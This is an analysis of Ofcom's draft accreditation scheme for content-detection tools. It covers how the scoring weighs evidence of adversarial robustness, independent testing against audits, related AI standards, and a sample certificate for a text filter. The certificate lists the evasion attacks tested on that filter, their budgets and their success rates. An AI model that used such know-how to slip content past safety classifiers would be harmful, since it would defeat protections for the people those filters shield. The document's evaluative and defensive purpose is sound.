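The score for each principle is calculated by applying the same formula to all the questions under it, so an objective with more questions counts for more. A tool needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each principle and 60 overall. The overall requirement excludes no additional tools, because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores and must be at least 60 if each of them is.

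A score of 80 for performance metrics measures how good the evidence is, not the percentage of illegal content the tool detects. The draft sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. It requires the developer to measure the false positive rate and other suitable metrics, and to show that the tool can detect the content and is suitable for its intended use.

An annex to Ofcom's advice gives illustrative questions for each objective. Five cover performance metrics, so a tool needs 20 of 25 points, which it can reach with four top grades. It could then score nothing on the fifth question, which might be the one about how the tool handles different kinds of input, such as text in different encodings. On the arithmetic alone, the fifth question could even be the one that covers the false positive rate, although Ofcom calls that metric mandatory.

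Some developers never see the data used to build or test their tool. If they can explain why they have no evidence on certain questions about data and bias, the assessor leaves those questions out of the calculation. The draft doesn't offer this exemption for any of the Robustness objectives.

### Evidence about attacks

Attacks come under Objective 3.5, the last of the five on Robustness. It requires that the tool "can effectively respond to a wide range of adversarial attacks" and stay accurate. Ofcom's annex has three illustrative questions on it:

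| Subject of the question | Evidence for 1 point | Evidence for 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk that people circumvent the tool | documented measures, limited testing for false positives and missed cases | suitable measures with detailed documentation, testing and regular monitoring |
| Adapting to new kinds of altered input | measures of limited scope or effect, few updates | suitable measures with detailed documentation, monitoring and proactive updates |
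| Resisting advanced attacks, with evidence from simulations | defences with minimal evidence that they work | suitable defences with detailed documentation and regular testing |

Suppose four developers submit evidence of different quality:

| Developer | Circumvention | Adaptation | Attack simulations | Points out of 15 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 40 | pass |
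| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20 | fail |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 33 | fail |
| D | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 40 | pass |

Developer A passes with no marks for attack simulations. Developer B fails despite some evidence on all three questions, because limited evidence earns only a fifth of the marks. To pass, a developer needs one top grade and at least one more point, and neither has to come from attack simulations. Misleading evidence also scores zero, the same as no evidence, at least in the calculation.

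The pass mark of 60 for the whole Robustness principle makes it harder for developer A to get through. Ofcom's annex has three questions on performance over time, four on recovery from failures, three on reliable operation and three on threats. If there are also five on secure development, the principle has 18 questions worth 90 points, and a tool needs 54. Developer A might have these grades:

| Objective | Grades | Points | Score |
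|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Secure development | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 17 of 25 | 68 |
| 3.2 Performance over time | 5, 5, 1 | 11 of 15 | 73 |
| 3.3 Recovery from failures | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| 3.4 Reliable operation | 5, 5, 1 | 11 of 15 | 73 |
| 3.5 Threats | 5, 1, 0 | 6 of 15 | 40 |
| Whole principle | | 57 of 90 | 63 |

The tool passes. If its grades for reliable operation were also 5, 1 and 0, it would still pass that objective with 40, but the score for the principle would fall to 52/90, or 58, and the application would fail. A developer with only 40 for threats must average 64 on the other Robustness questions. Tools with weak evidence on most of those questions would fail, but a developer can pass without simulating an attack. Developer A could raise the score from 58 to 62 by improving one grade from 1 to 5, for instance with better tests of how the tool runs on slow internet connections.

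In this example, a top grade for attack simulations adds 5.6 points to the Robustness score and 1.7 to the overall score. A developer with limited resources may well decide to earn these points elsewhere, since realistic attacks take time and can produce embarrassing results.

The questions are not part of the standards and Ofcom will set the final list, so it could give attacks more weight without asking the government to change the standards. For example, it could keep the questions on circumvention and adaptation and replace the one on simulations with four, on topics such as types of attack, query budgets, readers' ratings and human testers. A developer with top grades on the first two questions and no points on the other four would then get 10 of 30 points, or 33%, and fail. Ofcom could also state in the questions what a simulation has to include to earn 5 points.

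Ofcom's illustrative questions don't specify a query budget, a number of edits or a detection rate that the tool must reach under attack. The assessor has to judge whether the developer's choices were reasonable, and those choices can greatly change the result. A developer could document in detail a test on old altered texts without ever running a new attack on the repaired filter. An assessor who knows the subject would notice, so the scheme needs assessors who can tell a strong attack from a weak one.

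### Independent testing or an audit

Ofcom's December 2024 *Technology Notices consultation* proposed an audit for every tool, with independent performance testing as a possible second stage. In that stage, Ofcom or an appointed tester would have run all tools in a category on the same data. The May 2026 advice kept only the audit.

MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory testing for now and had legal and technical concerns. Ofcom also cites the cost and complexity of independent testing, both for itself and for developers. It feared that such testing would deter developers from applying, which might leave a service that received a notice with few accredited tools to choose from.

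The cost argument is hard to judge because Ofcom did not examine the costs of either approach in detail in 2024, reasoning that applying is voluntary. Several respondents had complained about the burden on small companies, but mostly about the burden of accreditation in general. Ofcom expects the audit to be manageable for companies that already document their work well.

Suitable test data is hard to find. A tester would need real or realistic illegal material and would have to store it lawfully. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious crime in the UK, asked who would supply, check and keep it. In 2024, Ofcom also considered how to keep the data up to date and how to reduce the risk that developers had already used it to build or test their tools.

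The NCA wanted test sets to have an explicit ratio of illegal to harmless content. Ofcom doesn't favour a fixed ratio but said that the data should ideally be mostly harmless, as on a real service. If one message in 10,000 is illegal, a realistic test set with 500 illegal messages would contain five million messages in total. But a tester can measure the detection rate and the false positive rate on separate samples of illegal and harmless messages, then calculate the result for any mixture.

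Ofcom also argues that it can't know at accreditation which service will use a tool. It prefers to look at the service when it considers a notice, and may then ask for an independent test of whether the tool suits that service. Waiting is reasonable for matters such as the number of messages or the mixture of languages, but a basic comparison of how two text filters handle misspellings can be done earlier. Because the later test is optional, a tool could go into use without any independent test.

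Some respondents to the 2024 proposals wanted more measurement. The NCA thought that testing all tools on the same data, including real abuse images, could build trust. The technology company Videntifier asked for a standard test database, or named industry databases, for tools that match fingerprints. X, the social network, wanted continuous evaluation, including on its own service. Another respondent pointed to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition programs that developers submit, and praised how quickly it returns results.

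Ofcom responded to the calls for common data by saying that it could not easily tell whether developers had run the tests honestly. They might, for example, process the data beforehand to inflate the results. This is a good reason not to rely on prescribed data in tests that developers run themselves, but they can do the same with data they have chosen, and the audit accepts those results. Having an independent tester run the tool would largely remove the problem. The audit partly makes up for not requiring this, because in Ofcom's illustrative questions the top grade for overall performance requires independently verified results, although the top grade for attack simulations does not.

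Independent testing would reveal little about robustness if the tester used only unaltered texts. In the Korean tests described earlier, the best classifier on ordinary text was the worst on altered text. A fixed set of altered texts would be better, but developers could train on similar ones. Tramèr and colleagues also found that an effective attack usually has to be designed for the particular defence. An audit has an advantage because an assessor can ask how the developer attacked the product's weak points.

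The two approaches could be combined for filters that read text. An independent tester would run the same short set of attacks on every filter, so that results are comparable, then spend a fixed number of days attacking each one with full knowledge of how it works. The audit would cover what a test can't measure, such as how quickly the developer responds to a new spelling. This would cost more than the present scheme, and whether it would deter applicants is unknown.

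### Three broader standards

Developers may also present certificates or declarations that cite general AI standards. None of the three below gives an operator a detection rate under attack.

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems from design to end of life, including security testing before release. Compliance is evidence that a developer follows these practices. The standard covers many kinds of AI and does not set a minimum level of robustness for text classifiers.

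ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, monitors its systems and corrects problems. The certificate belongs to the organisation, and the standard requires no particular test result for a filter, so a certified company can sell both robust and fragile filters.

The draft standard prEN 18282, from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, covers the cybersecurity of AI systems. It is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The Act does not specify how many such inputs a system must withstand. Because the draft can still change, a developer who claims to follow it should state which version.

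### A sample certificate

Before buying a filter, an operator needs to know what the tester did and found. The sample below is for the cinema's repaired filter. It uses the invented detection rates from the earlier retest and adds invented results for readers and human testers. All confidence intervals are 95% intervals.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Filter | Review Filter 3.2, complete with its look-alike table and spelling corrector |
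| Intended use | English film reviews of up to 100 words |
| Threshold | 58% |
| Tester | An independent laboratory, which chose the texts and attacks and tested the filter in September 2026 |
| Unaltered texts | The filter caught 440 of 500 negative reviews (88%) and wrongly flagged 250 of 5,000 favourable ones (5%). |
| Attacks | DeepWordBug, TextBugger without word replacement, human-written variants from ANTHRO, random typos, and a search designed for this filter |
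| Budgets | Levenshtein distance of up to 5 per review. Each search had 500 queries per review and saw the scores. Random typos had 50 attempts per review. |
| Result under attack | With all attacks combined text by text, the filter still caught 230 of 500 negative reviews (46%, interval 42–50%). |
| Readers' ratings | Three readers judged each of the 210 altered reviews that got through. Most of them could not understand 42. If these count as failed attacks, the filter caught 54%. |
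| Human testing | 60 people each tried to get ten blocked reviews published, with up to 20 attempts per review, and saw only the filter's decisions. Those who could change only the spelling succeeded with 28% (interval 21–35%). Those who could also reword the review succeeded with 55% (interval 47–63%). Readers confirmed that these reviews were still negative. |
| Mathematical proof | None |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, reviews split over several posts |
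| Expiry | 30 September 2027, or any earlier change to the version, the threshold or the preprocessing |

The human results are percentages of the reviews that the filter blocked at first, so an operator has to calculate the attack tools' results the same way to compare them. Of the 440 blocked reviews, the tools got 210 (48%) through, including 168 (38%) that were still readable. In this invented case, the tools did better than people who could only change the spelling but worse than people who could reword the reviews. A certificate with only the tools' results would have made the filter seem more secure than it is against a visitor who rewrites the review.

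The results hold only for the stated threshold, so an operator who wants a different one would need results for that threshold. The laboratory could test two or three thresholds from the start and report the results for each.

Publishing all this might help people evade the filter. In its response to Ofcom, Google warned that the accreditation process could expose information about detection methods to such people. The sample certificate lists the types of attack and their success rates, but not the spellings that worked or the rules in the look-alike table. The laboratory would keep the altered texts and detailed settings in the full test report and show them only to the operator, the authority and other testers who agree to protect them.

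The certificate's twelve-month term is a choice, since no evidence shows how long such results remain valid. But people keep changing how they disguise text, so the attacks a certificate covers gradually become less like those the filter faces. Under a notice that lasts 36 months, the filter would need at least two further tests.

Cyacomb asked Ofcom which changes a developer could make to a tool without losing its accreditation, and Ofcom said it would consider the effect of software updates when it sets up the scheme. Ofcom's sample application form asks for the version history and a summary of the main changes since any earlier accreditation. Under a strict rule like the one in the sample certificate, even adding a newly discovered spelling to the look-alike table would end the certificate, which could discourage developers from making such updates. The authority could instead accept small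 updates if the developer reruns the saved attacks and the harmless texts and reports the results within a few days, but still require a full test for a new classifier or a new threshold.
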